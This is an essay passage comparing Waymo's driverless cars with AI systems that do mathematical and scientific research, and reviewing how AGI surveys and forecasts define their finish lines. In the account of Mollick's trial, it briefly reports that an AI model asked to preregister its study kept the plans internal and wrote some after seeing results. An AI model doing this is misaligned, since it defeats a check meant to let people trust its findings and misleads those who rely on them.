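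### How a car decides what to do

A driverless car repeats a cycle many times a second, starting with perception. It combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and matches them to its map to find its own position. It then picks out the other road users and estimates each one's position and speed.

The software then predicts several possible movements for everyone nearby, including how they may respond to the car. For example, if a pedestrian is standing near the front bumper of a double-parked delivery van, the software may give a 95% chance that she stays where she is and a 5% chance that she steps out.

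In planning, the software generates many possible paths and speeds for the next few seconds and scores them for safety, legality, comfort and progress. Passing the van without slowing scores well if the pedestrian stays where she is and terribly if she steps out, so even a 5% chance that she steps out may be enough to give a slower path the best score. The car begins to follow that path, and a fraction of a second later the cycle starts again with new readings.

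Much of the safety benefit may come from doing this quickly and without lapses. At 25 mph, a car that starts braking hard after 0.2 seconds needs about 11 metres to stop, while a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 26. In January 2026 a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV into the path of a Waymo car, which slowed from 17 mph to under 6 before it hit the child, according to a company statement in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). The child had minor injuries. A machine can brake this quickly without understanding why children run into roads.

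### General models inside driving systems

Engineers used to build perception, prediction and planning as separate programs. Many now train large neural networks to do several of these jobs together, and some start with a vision-language model already trained on an enormous collection of images and text on many subjects.

In 2024 Waymo researchers described EMMA, an experimental model they built on Google's Gemini. It takes in camera images and written instructions and produces the car's future path as text. The researchers acknowledged that it could handle only a few images at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a great deal of computing power. By late 2025, Waymo was describing a two-part design for the system that drives its cars. One part processes sensor readings for fast reactions. The other is a vision-language model, trained with Gemini's help, for rare situations where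 the meaning of the scene matters, such as a burning vehicle that leaves just enough room to pass.

A car may avoid a burning vehicle because of what a model learned from text and pictures unrelated to driving, which weakens the contrast between a driving system and a general one. But companies also compress large models into smaller ones that run in the car, and train them to produce only driving decisions. It is unclear how much general knowledge the smaller models retain. The finished car still cannot answer a chemistry question, and anyone testing it would find only an ability to drive.

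Engineers' use of a general model suggests that they find broad knowledge useful for handling rare events. It does not show that such knowledge is necessary, because Waymo ran driverless taxis for years before it described this design.

### The people who help

A Waymo car can also request advice from remote staff when its software is uncertain how to proceed, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The staff do not watch the car continuously or steer it, and its software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car, The Star reported in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026),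 a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

Markey's office asked seven companies how often their staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer. Waymo's other figures give a rough upper limit on how much help its cars receive. With 70 people on duty at any time, its staff work 11,760 hours a week. The cars drove about four million miles a week, which would take some 267,000 hours at an average of 15 mph. If each person helps one car at a time, cars can be receiving help for at most about 4% of their driving time, so the staff can't be doing most of the driving.

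But the cars could still request help often. If each request took 30 seconds and the staff were always busy, the fleet would make one request about every three miles. Requests are probably much less frequent than that, since staff must have spare time for busy periods, but the published numbers aren't enough to work out how much less.

Phil Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the question is whether the car and its remote assistant are safe together. Waymo's crash figures measure their combined safety, so they cannot show how safely the software would drive alone, which is what matters for judging the machine's abilities.

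Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help as one of the abilities an AGI should have, so a driverless car's requests for help don't in themselves show a lack of intelligence. But a competent adult rarely has to phone someone to find out how to get round a badly parked lorry. When the car requests help, a person with general intelligence supplies the judgment that the software lacks or rates as too unreliable to act on.

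Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a case in which a remote assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. All seven companies had said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### Floods, closed ramps and dark traffic lights

In April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road in San Antonio. The software detected the hazard and slowed the car, but let it drive into the water, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 cars and first changed its maps and tightened its weather limits. These changes kept the cars away from such roads but did not make them better at judging water.

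A second recall, of 3,871 cars, followed in June. Waymo vehicles had entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, Motor1 reports, and some had driven past ramp closure signs (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo had already stopped freeway driving while it worked on a fix.

People also drive into floods and ignore signs, so one such mistake does not show that a car lacks something every person has. Unlike people, though, thousands of cars share the same software. Regulators estimated that 100% of the cars in the flood recall had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). When one human driver misjudges a flooded road, the driver behind may well judge it correctly. An advantage of shared software is that engineers can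 correct every car at once, which nobody can do for human drivers.

A small team of staff can help a large fleet of driverless cars only when few of the cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock. Waymo later explained that its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm, and that the power cut produced a surge of these requests.

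In each of these episodes, people had to change the software in Waymo's cars, answer the cars' queries or restrict where they could go. The cars therefore fell short of "broad" generalization, which Chollet associates with Level 5 and which allows no further human help.

### The learner and the fleet

Yann LeCun has often said that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Many US states require more supervised practice, typically around 50 hours. At an average of 25 mph, a learner would drive 1,250 miles in that time. Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, more than 200,000 times as many, not counting test miles with a person at the wheel or billions of miles in simulation.

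Counting the teenager's sixteen earlier years reduces the gap but does not close it. At 14 waking hours a day, those years come to about 80,000 hours, and she spent very little of that time studying traffic. Waymo's driverless miles would take about 18 million hours at 15 mph, more than 200 times as many.

However, Waymo drove most of those miles to carry passengers, after its software was already good enough to go without a driver, so they shouldn't all be counted as training. The miles also provide evidence that the cars are safe. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without any deaths to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is lower. The teenager doesn't have to meet this standard. Her examiner watches her for less than an hour and can assume that someone who parks well will also recognize a flood, whereas a machine that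 parks well has to be shown separately to recognize one.

The teenager also doesn't drive as well as the fleet yet. New drivers crash much more than experienced ones, so a fair comparison would use a competent adult and count several more years of driving. Even so, an adult who drives 12,000 miles a year for ten years has covered only 120,000 miles.

Human drivers and driverless cars may differ most clearly in how they handle a new place. A woman who learned to drive in Phoenix can rent a car in Madrid and set off within the hour. Waymo plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and will begin with human drivers mapping the streets, followed by tests with specialists on board, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Some of this caution is about safety and permits rather than ability, but Waymo still uses the detailed mapping that Muehlhauser called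 a cheat in 2013.

### Whether Level 5 would need more

Waymo's cars cannot resolve a dispute by talking, cook or form a hypothesis about anything off the road, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated their generality at only G.2. But the cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. Good driving within limits therefore does not require general intelligence, as Muehlhauser warned.

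Waymo chooses the streets, keeps its cars out of some kinds of weather and has people ready to answer requests for guidance from the cars. These limits exclude many of the situations covered by the claim that unrestricted driving is AGI-complete, so Waymo's service does not refute that claim. The five areas in its safety figures get no appreciable snow. Denver does, so the winter of 2026–27 should provide some evidence about how well the cars drive in it.

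Waymo's growth gives some reason to think that companies can keep extending these limits without building an AGI. The service went from one city to 15 in six years and has kept an advantage over human drivers. Yet all 15 are large American cities, and the remaining roads may be harder in ways that more of the same work would not overcome. The most useful evidence would be the number of requests for help per thousand miles in each city and year, which the companies do not publish. If that number fell steadily towards zero as cars moved onto snowy, unmapped and badly marked roads, and the software could still only drive, that would be strong evidence that driving is not AGI-complete.

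A company might instead reach Level 5 by putting a capable general model in every car. That would not show whether a narrower system could do the same. The model would also not be an example of the driving system in question, because it could do other things besides drive.

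## Systems that do research but do not drive

The general models that companies are starting to put into cars already do part of scientists' work. In 2026, AI systems did each step of research, from choosing the question to judging the result, in at least one project, but people usually did at least one of the steps in any given project.

### Choosing the question

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) sorts the work of the company's coding agents into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The agents' output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of it. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

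In mathematics, outsiders cannot tell whether an unreleased OpenAI model only solved problems it was given or also wrote some of them. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 of the model's manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suspect that the model wrote some of the questions, because they are very specific or contradict what experts believed. OpenAI has not published its prompts and did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

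In other cases the origin of the question is clear. Claude Fable 5 helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July, after a mathematician at the University of Chicago suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, but found a weaker result that Anthropic calls an unintended by-product of the original request. Human scientists often find their questions in the same way.

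The most complete example comes from Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He asked the model to find an unsolved empirical problem in his field, find data, write a paper and have other agents criticize it. The model chose to study the effects of changing the fee for registering a company. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable changes, which suggests many of the extra companies did little business. Mollick chose only the field, and spent less than an hour on work he thinks would have taken people months.

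### Finding an approach and carrying it out

Some systems need little help once they have a problem to work on. In the August project, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 subordinate agents to check its approaches. Its supervisors did little more than tell it to keep going, according to Scientific American, which relied on Anthropic's account. Blind search through possible proofs would need far more than 650 attempts, so Claude must have been selecting plausible ideas.

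OpenAI says its model spent about 88 hours on its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, followed by 17 hours of formalization and verification (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*).

In February, mathematicians organized First Proof, a challenge meant to measure what a model can do alone. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), entrants had a week to have AI models solve ten research-level questions, and the rules barred mathematical help from people. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers attempts at all ten, but OpenAI's team drew on feedback from experts, which makes the model's own contribution hard to isolate.

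People are more involved in AI companies' everyday research. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure would rise if the agents worked more slowly or tried more approaches that failed.

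OpenAI also reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company used an automated classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The interventions could have ranged from one-line corrections to rescues of failing attempts, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much the agents depended on people.

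Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September it reported 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and "leading" is a looser standard than finishing a task without help. The two companies' figures cannot be compared, and neither comes from an outside test.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test from July. The researchers gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. These cases show that a system can write and run all the code for a study without producing research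 that experts accept, which company figures on agent activity would not reveal. However, two case studies cannot establish a failure rate, and both models now have stronger successors.

### Who checked the results

Mollick's trial had a similar weakness. He asked the model to preregister its study, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods in advance so that a researcher cannot adjust them to fit the data. The model kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. It also answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing, so the paper grew to 182 pages.

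On a first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but not publishable as it stood. GPT-6 Pro, which he used as a reviewer, twice found problems that needed fixing. The model went through nearly every step of research with very little direction, but nobody yet knows whether its finding is right, because no person, including Mollick, has fully checked the results.

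OpenAI's manuscripts received more scrutiny. Within a day of releasing 722 of them, the company withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised another 14. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure includes only errors found by then.

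About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious.

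Number theorists have closely studied one of the October results, which concerns the Riemann zeta function. The function's zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how closely the primes follow a simple estimate of their frequency. The Riemann hypothesis states that, apart from the negative even integers, every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The October result, known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8. Experts told Quanta Magazine (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026) that the proof introduces no new concepts but combines well-known ideas in a surprising way, a description that also fits many human discoveries.

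Outside mathematics, people can even dispute who made a discovery. On 23 September Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, people may have given the model the observation that mattered most. Judging Claude's part would require a record of what the researchers told it and what it added.

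### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper.

Anyone can run the code through Lean's kernel, a small program that checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check does not depend on another language model's judgment. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The greater danger is that the code proves a slightly different theorem from the one its author claims.

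A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Sutherland also ran a verification on his own computer.

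This is much stronger evidence than any company's figures about its own research. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, though Alpöge also claims a more general version.

Understanding the proof will take longer. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its Prize* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says that no human yet fully understands it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), that he did not yet understand it, though he said the computer checks proofs far more strictly than he does.

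The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI and released on the same day (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He says it is not ready for submission.

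The proof took six weeks, according to a BBC report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach, and that near the end Claude outpaced him and made advances that relied on some mathematics he had not mastered. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the result seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide, unlike other recent AI proofs. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse (Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*).

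This was not autonomous research by the strict standard, since the question was 167 years old and a person guided the choice of approach. But if a doctoral student had done Claude's part under Alpöge's supervision, people would readily call it research. Anyone who says that current AI "cannot do research" must now mean something narrower, such as that it cannot reliably choose good questions or judge its own results.

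The proof is much weaker evidence of ability in experimental science. In mathematics, a system can use Lean to check immediately whether a step is valid. The chemist with the unreliable catalyst has no such check, and her apparatus may give misleading results. Understanding AI raises the possibility that skill at solving the hardest mathematical problems does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

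### General models asked to drive

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Yann LeCun observed that Level 5 driving still did not exist, El Cronista reports. Specialized systems already drive well under limited conditions, but a system that does research but cannot drive is a general system, so tests of general-purpose models are more relevant to it. The tests described here date from 2023 to 2025, so they are more useful for understanding why such models fail than for estimating how well the models of late 2026 would drive.

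*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) had the language model GPT-3.5 drive on a simulated highway. Software described the surrounding traffic in words, and the model chose whether to speed up, slow down or change lanes. Because the model was given this description and the simulator waited for each answer, neither a lack of cameras nor slow reactions could explain a crash. Without examples of earlier decisions to consult, the model usually failed after a few moves because it reasoned poorly about traffic. It did much better when it could draw on a store of past decisions, including corrected mistakes.

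In *On the Road with GPT-4V(ision)* (2023), Wen, Fu and colleagues showed a newer model images from real roads and asked what was happening and what a driver should do. The model was good at interpreting unusual scenes and guessing what other road users intended, but it had trouble with directions, traffic lights and spatial relations. A person with those weaknesses would be a dangerous driver even in a perfect car. The test did not require the model to control a car, so the errors cannot be blamed on missing equipment.

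Speed limited the language models in an experiment at Purdue University. Cui, Yang and colleagues put the models in a real car to turn spoken requests, such as to hurry up, into instructions for a conventional driving system (*Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*). The models took about 1.6 seconds on average to process a command. At 25 mph, a car travels 18 metres in that time. A surprised driver may take almost as long to brake, but keeps steering in the meantime. In the Purdue car, the conventional system steered while the language model processed the command.

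Robots provide evidence about what further training can add. For *RT-2* (2023), Google DeepMind took models that had learned from images and text on the web and trained them further on recorded robot movements, so that their output could control a robot's arm. In unfamiliar situations the robot succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model without that general knowledge. It had two main limitations. It learned no new motions from the web, only new uses for motions in the robot data, and its largest version could issue only one to three commands a second.

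Butter-Bench, a 2025 test by Andon Labs, had language models direct a robot vacuum cleaner through household tasks connected with delivering butter, such as finding the right package and waiting for someone to take it. Other software handled fine control. The best model scored 40%. People who controlled the robot averaged 95%, so the hardware was good enough. The models did worst at planning routes with several steps and at understanding what people wanted.

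These tests suggest more than one reason why general models drive badly. Faster computers could change the Purdue result, and more practice could let RT-2 learn new motions. Poor spatial reasoning counts against a system's generality even under definitions limited to cognitive tasks. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 give reason to expect better spatial reasoning from newer models, but those games pause for each move, so the scores don't show that a model could handle a busy junction.

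### Why research might matter more

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sets aside the term AGI when discussing the AI systems most likely to transform the world. He instead considers a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA, which would be AI that can do essentially everything people do to speed up science and technology.

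Karnofsky's argument depends on a feedback loop. For much of history, a larger population produced more ideas, better ideas produced more food and other resources, and these supported a still larger population. The loop weakened when richer people stopped having more children. Automated researchers could restore it, because new technology would pay for more computers, which could run more automated researchers.

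Whether research "takes off" depends on how quickly problems become harder, not only on whether machines can do research. Suppose the first advance takes 12 months and every advance doubles the speed of research. If each advance is also 1.5 times as hard as the one before, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. Without other limits, any number of advances would fit into 48 months. If each is three times as hard, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster.

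Work that AI cannot speed up also limits overall progress. If AI does 80% of a project ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole project goes only about 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, and it does not expect overall progress to keep up with its measures of agent activity.

Driving has no comparable loop, because a better driving system saves time and lives but does not design its successor. Engineers can use data from its journeys to improve it, though mainly at driving. A capable research system, however, might write and train the driving program that it lacks. Under Nilsson's employment test, which is based on whether a machine could automate a job, that might be enough to excuse its own inability to drive.

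Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, gives a different reason to focus on science. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he uses "STEM-level AGI" to mean a system with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as humans do. He argues that people can do astrophysics even though evolution never selected them for it, so the machinery they use must be general enough to work on problems it was not shaped to solve.

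That inference is sound for people but weaker for machines. Developers train models on mathematics and science, so a brilliant proof may reflect that training, much as Deep Blue's chess reflected its designers' work. Bensinger's condition that the system can reason about all the hard sciences helps, because success in one heavily trained field would not meet it. The Riemann proof is impressive evidence, but from only one field. A model that could also find out why a catalyst fails in summer would be closer to meeting the condition.

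Hassabis's Einstein test deals with the problem of training more directly. The examiners know the answer, general relativity, but the system's training material stops at 1911 and so does not contain it. The test also requires the system to produce a new theory, whereas a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis starts with an exact statement of what to prove.

A 1911 library would still contain many of the ideas and observations needed for general relativity. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. Riemann had laid the foundations of the geometry Einstein would need. Einstein himself had already argued that gravity bends light, although his figure for the bending was only half the correct one. The system would have to connect these and finish the theory.

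Running the test fairly would be difficult. A single later textbook in the training data could reveal the answer, and so could an examiner who suggested that gravity might involve curved space and time. Much less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train current models, so a failure might reflect a lack of data rather than a lack of ability. The test would also cover only one discovery. A series of tests with different cut-off dates, in biology and chemistry as well as physics, would provide better evidence that a system could do science in general.

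### Important without being general

The main objection is that a system can be important without being general. AlphaFold changed biology, but it performs a single task. A machine that could only design better AI models could set off Karnofsky's feedback loop and still be unable to teach a class, settle a quarrel between neighbours or cook a meal.

Karnofsky largely accepts this. He writes that something narrower than AGI, as PASTA might be, would be enough to make this century the most important in history. The objection therefore counts against using PASTA as a definition of AGI but does not refute his argument. It applies less to Bensinger, because he treats science as evidence of a general ability to reason. But a system that reasoned well about every hard science could still misunderstand why someone was upset, and most people would consider that a gap in its generality.

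Many definitions would count a generalist system that cannot do science as AGI, but a government that feared a sudden acceleration in research would have much less reason to worry about it than about a system that does research but does not drive. It would still have some reason, because the generalist could take over the paperwork and laboratory chores that keep human scientists from their own research.

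## What surveys and forecasts treat as the finish line

Like Karnofsky, AI Impacts avoids the term AGI. This research project, led by Katja Grace, has conducted the longest-running survey of AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that earlier editions had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The fourth edition came out in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024.

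### Every task and every occupation

The survey has two finish lines, high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor. The first is reached "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents are to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

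The driving system, the generalist that cannot do science and the researcher that cannot drive all fail both standards, because each lacks a required ability. But neither standard requires one machine to have every ability. Thousands of narrow machines, including the driving system, could together meet either standard, even if none of them could learn anything outside its own job.

Researchers forecast that full automation will become feasible decades after high-level machine intelligence, but it should be feasible no later. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. In the newest edition of the survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2042 and full automation a 50% chance only by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. *Thousands of AI Authors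 on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the 2023 edition's dates as 2047 and 2116.

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) calls the two ideas "conceptually similar", and Portfolio reports that the survey team is unsure why the dates differ so much. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, each person saw only one of the questions, which is one reason nobody noticed the conflict while answering. The people asked about full automation had also just considered several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has been thinking about surgeons may well give a later date than someone asked about "every task", which is easy to read as "tasks in general".

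The answers don't show whether many respondents read it that way. If they did, the 2042 date is for a looser standard than the survey's wording sets, and the generalist might meet that standard.

In an older survey from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name for a much easier goal. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The generalist passes that test. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives 2040 as the overall median date for a 50% chance, close to the 2042 in the newest AI Impacts survey. The later group therefore expected machines to do everything by about the time the earlier group expected them to do most jobs, a change in expert opinion over a decade that the dates alone don't show.

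### Whether driving or research would come first

The forecasts in the 2016 AI Impacts survey can now be compared with ten years of events. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the researchers surveyed gave machines a 50% chance of driving a truck better than people by 2027. They expected machines to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals only around 2060, and to be able to do an AI researcher's job decades after driving a truck.

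The mathematical task required machines to think of such theorems and prove them, routinely and on their own. Neither the Riemann proof nor OpenAI's manuscripts clearly meets that standard, given how much people may have contributed, but machines have come close more than 30 years earlier than forecast. Driverless cars still operate only within set limits. The truck forecast has a year left and may still prove correct, but researchers greatly overestimated how far mathematics would lag behind driving.

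More recent forecasts varied widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was by 2040 to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. If the November proof counts as AI's work, AI solved one 14 years before the deadline. That would be evidence that the more confident group understood the technology better, although one event cannot refute a forecast of 30%.

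AI research has also changed faster than the 2016 respondents expected. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that leading companies are close to handing all the execution of this work, such as writing code and preparing training data, to AI. By November, OpenAI was using 5.7 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from 3.1 in mid-August. But execution is only part of a researcher's job. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

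The same paper nevertheless says that AI research "may well be automated before most other work", because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Driving is less digital and has fewer such measures. A computer can check a proof far more easily than it can test a car in every kind of weather. The 2016 respondents may have put too much weight on how hard each job is for people.

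Many members of the public also expect AI to make great discoveries before it can do ordinary jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults and 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with over half of Anthropic's staff. These expectations are consistent, because a discovery takes only one success, while a job requires doing many different tasks reliably. Someone who expects AI to make such a discovery but not to do most of their job by 2030 is imagining something closer to the researcher that cannot drive than to the generalist.

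### Non-physical occupations

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives a median date for AGI's arrival of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

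The driver fails this test because it can't do any office job. The generalist also fails, because the test covers mainly non-physical occupations, and the system would have to outperform nine in ten mathematicians and theoretical physicists. The researcher doesn't need to drive to pass, but it can do only most desk work, so it fails unless someone fills the remaining gaps. One gap might be understanding traffic, because the remote staff who advise driverless cars work at desks and need to understand road scenes.

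The institute's panel expects much more modest abilities far sooner. The median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. Superforecasters say 2028 and the public says 2037. So the median expert thinks a machine could do a full day's programming fairly reliably two decades before AGI. That forecast makes sense if AGI has to outperform leading professionals in every office job, but it would be strange if AGI required only a broad range of abilities.

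The AGI forecast also depends on what panelists will say in the future. The median panelist gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Forecasts like this are easy to misreport. In another forecast, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest description of AI in 2030. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute presented this figure as the probability of rapid AI progress by that year. But an expert who was certain that progress would be slower could still give that answer if they expected some colleagues to disagree. The institute later corrected its report.

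### Fixed sets of tests

Metaculus avoids disputes about opinion by listing tests. Its question about the first general AI system requires one system to converse for two hours with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects and solve programming problems. The easier question, about "weakly general" AI, combines a simpler conversation test with a language puzzle, school mathematics and an old video game, and has no robotic task.

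In late July 2026, the Metaculus forecasts were October 2032 for the full version of artificial general intelligence and August 2028 for the weak version. Both questions require someone to test the system and announce the result, so the dates depend partly on whether anyone does so.

None of the tests involves driving or original research. The generalist should pass them all, since the science exam questions require existing knowledge. The researcher should pass the weak version, but it fails the full one if it cannot control a robot's hands, because that version requires building a toy car.

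Individual commentators use other criteria. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. The generalist meets this definition without being able to do research, because scientists hold well under 10% of those jobs. The table compares the criteria but omits the survey of 2012 and 2013.

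| Finish line | The driver | The generalist without science | The researcher that cannot drive | Date for a 50% chance, or median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's weak version | Fails | Passes | Passes | August 2028 |
| Metaculus's full version | Fails | Passes | Passes only if it can control a robot's hands | October 2032 |
| 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Fails | Passes | Passes if its desk work covers 90% of them | 2034 |
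| Every task | Fails | Fails | Fails | 2042 |
| Every mainly non-physical occupation, above the 90th percentile | Fails | Fails | Fails unless it can do all desk work | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Every occupation | Fails | Fails | Fails | 2098 |

The criteria that the generalist passes have the earliest dates, as we should expect if forecasters pay attention to the definitions, because easier goals should arrive sooner. But the date for "every task" is eight years earlier than the date for "every mainly non-physical occupation", even though "every task" is plainly harder. Different people made the forecasts at different times, so some of the differences may reflect who answered.

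### Surveys that use the term AGI

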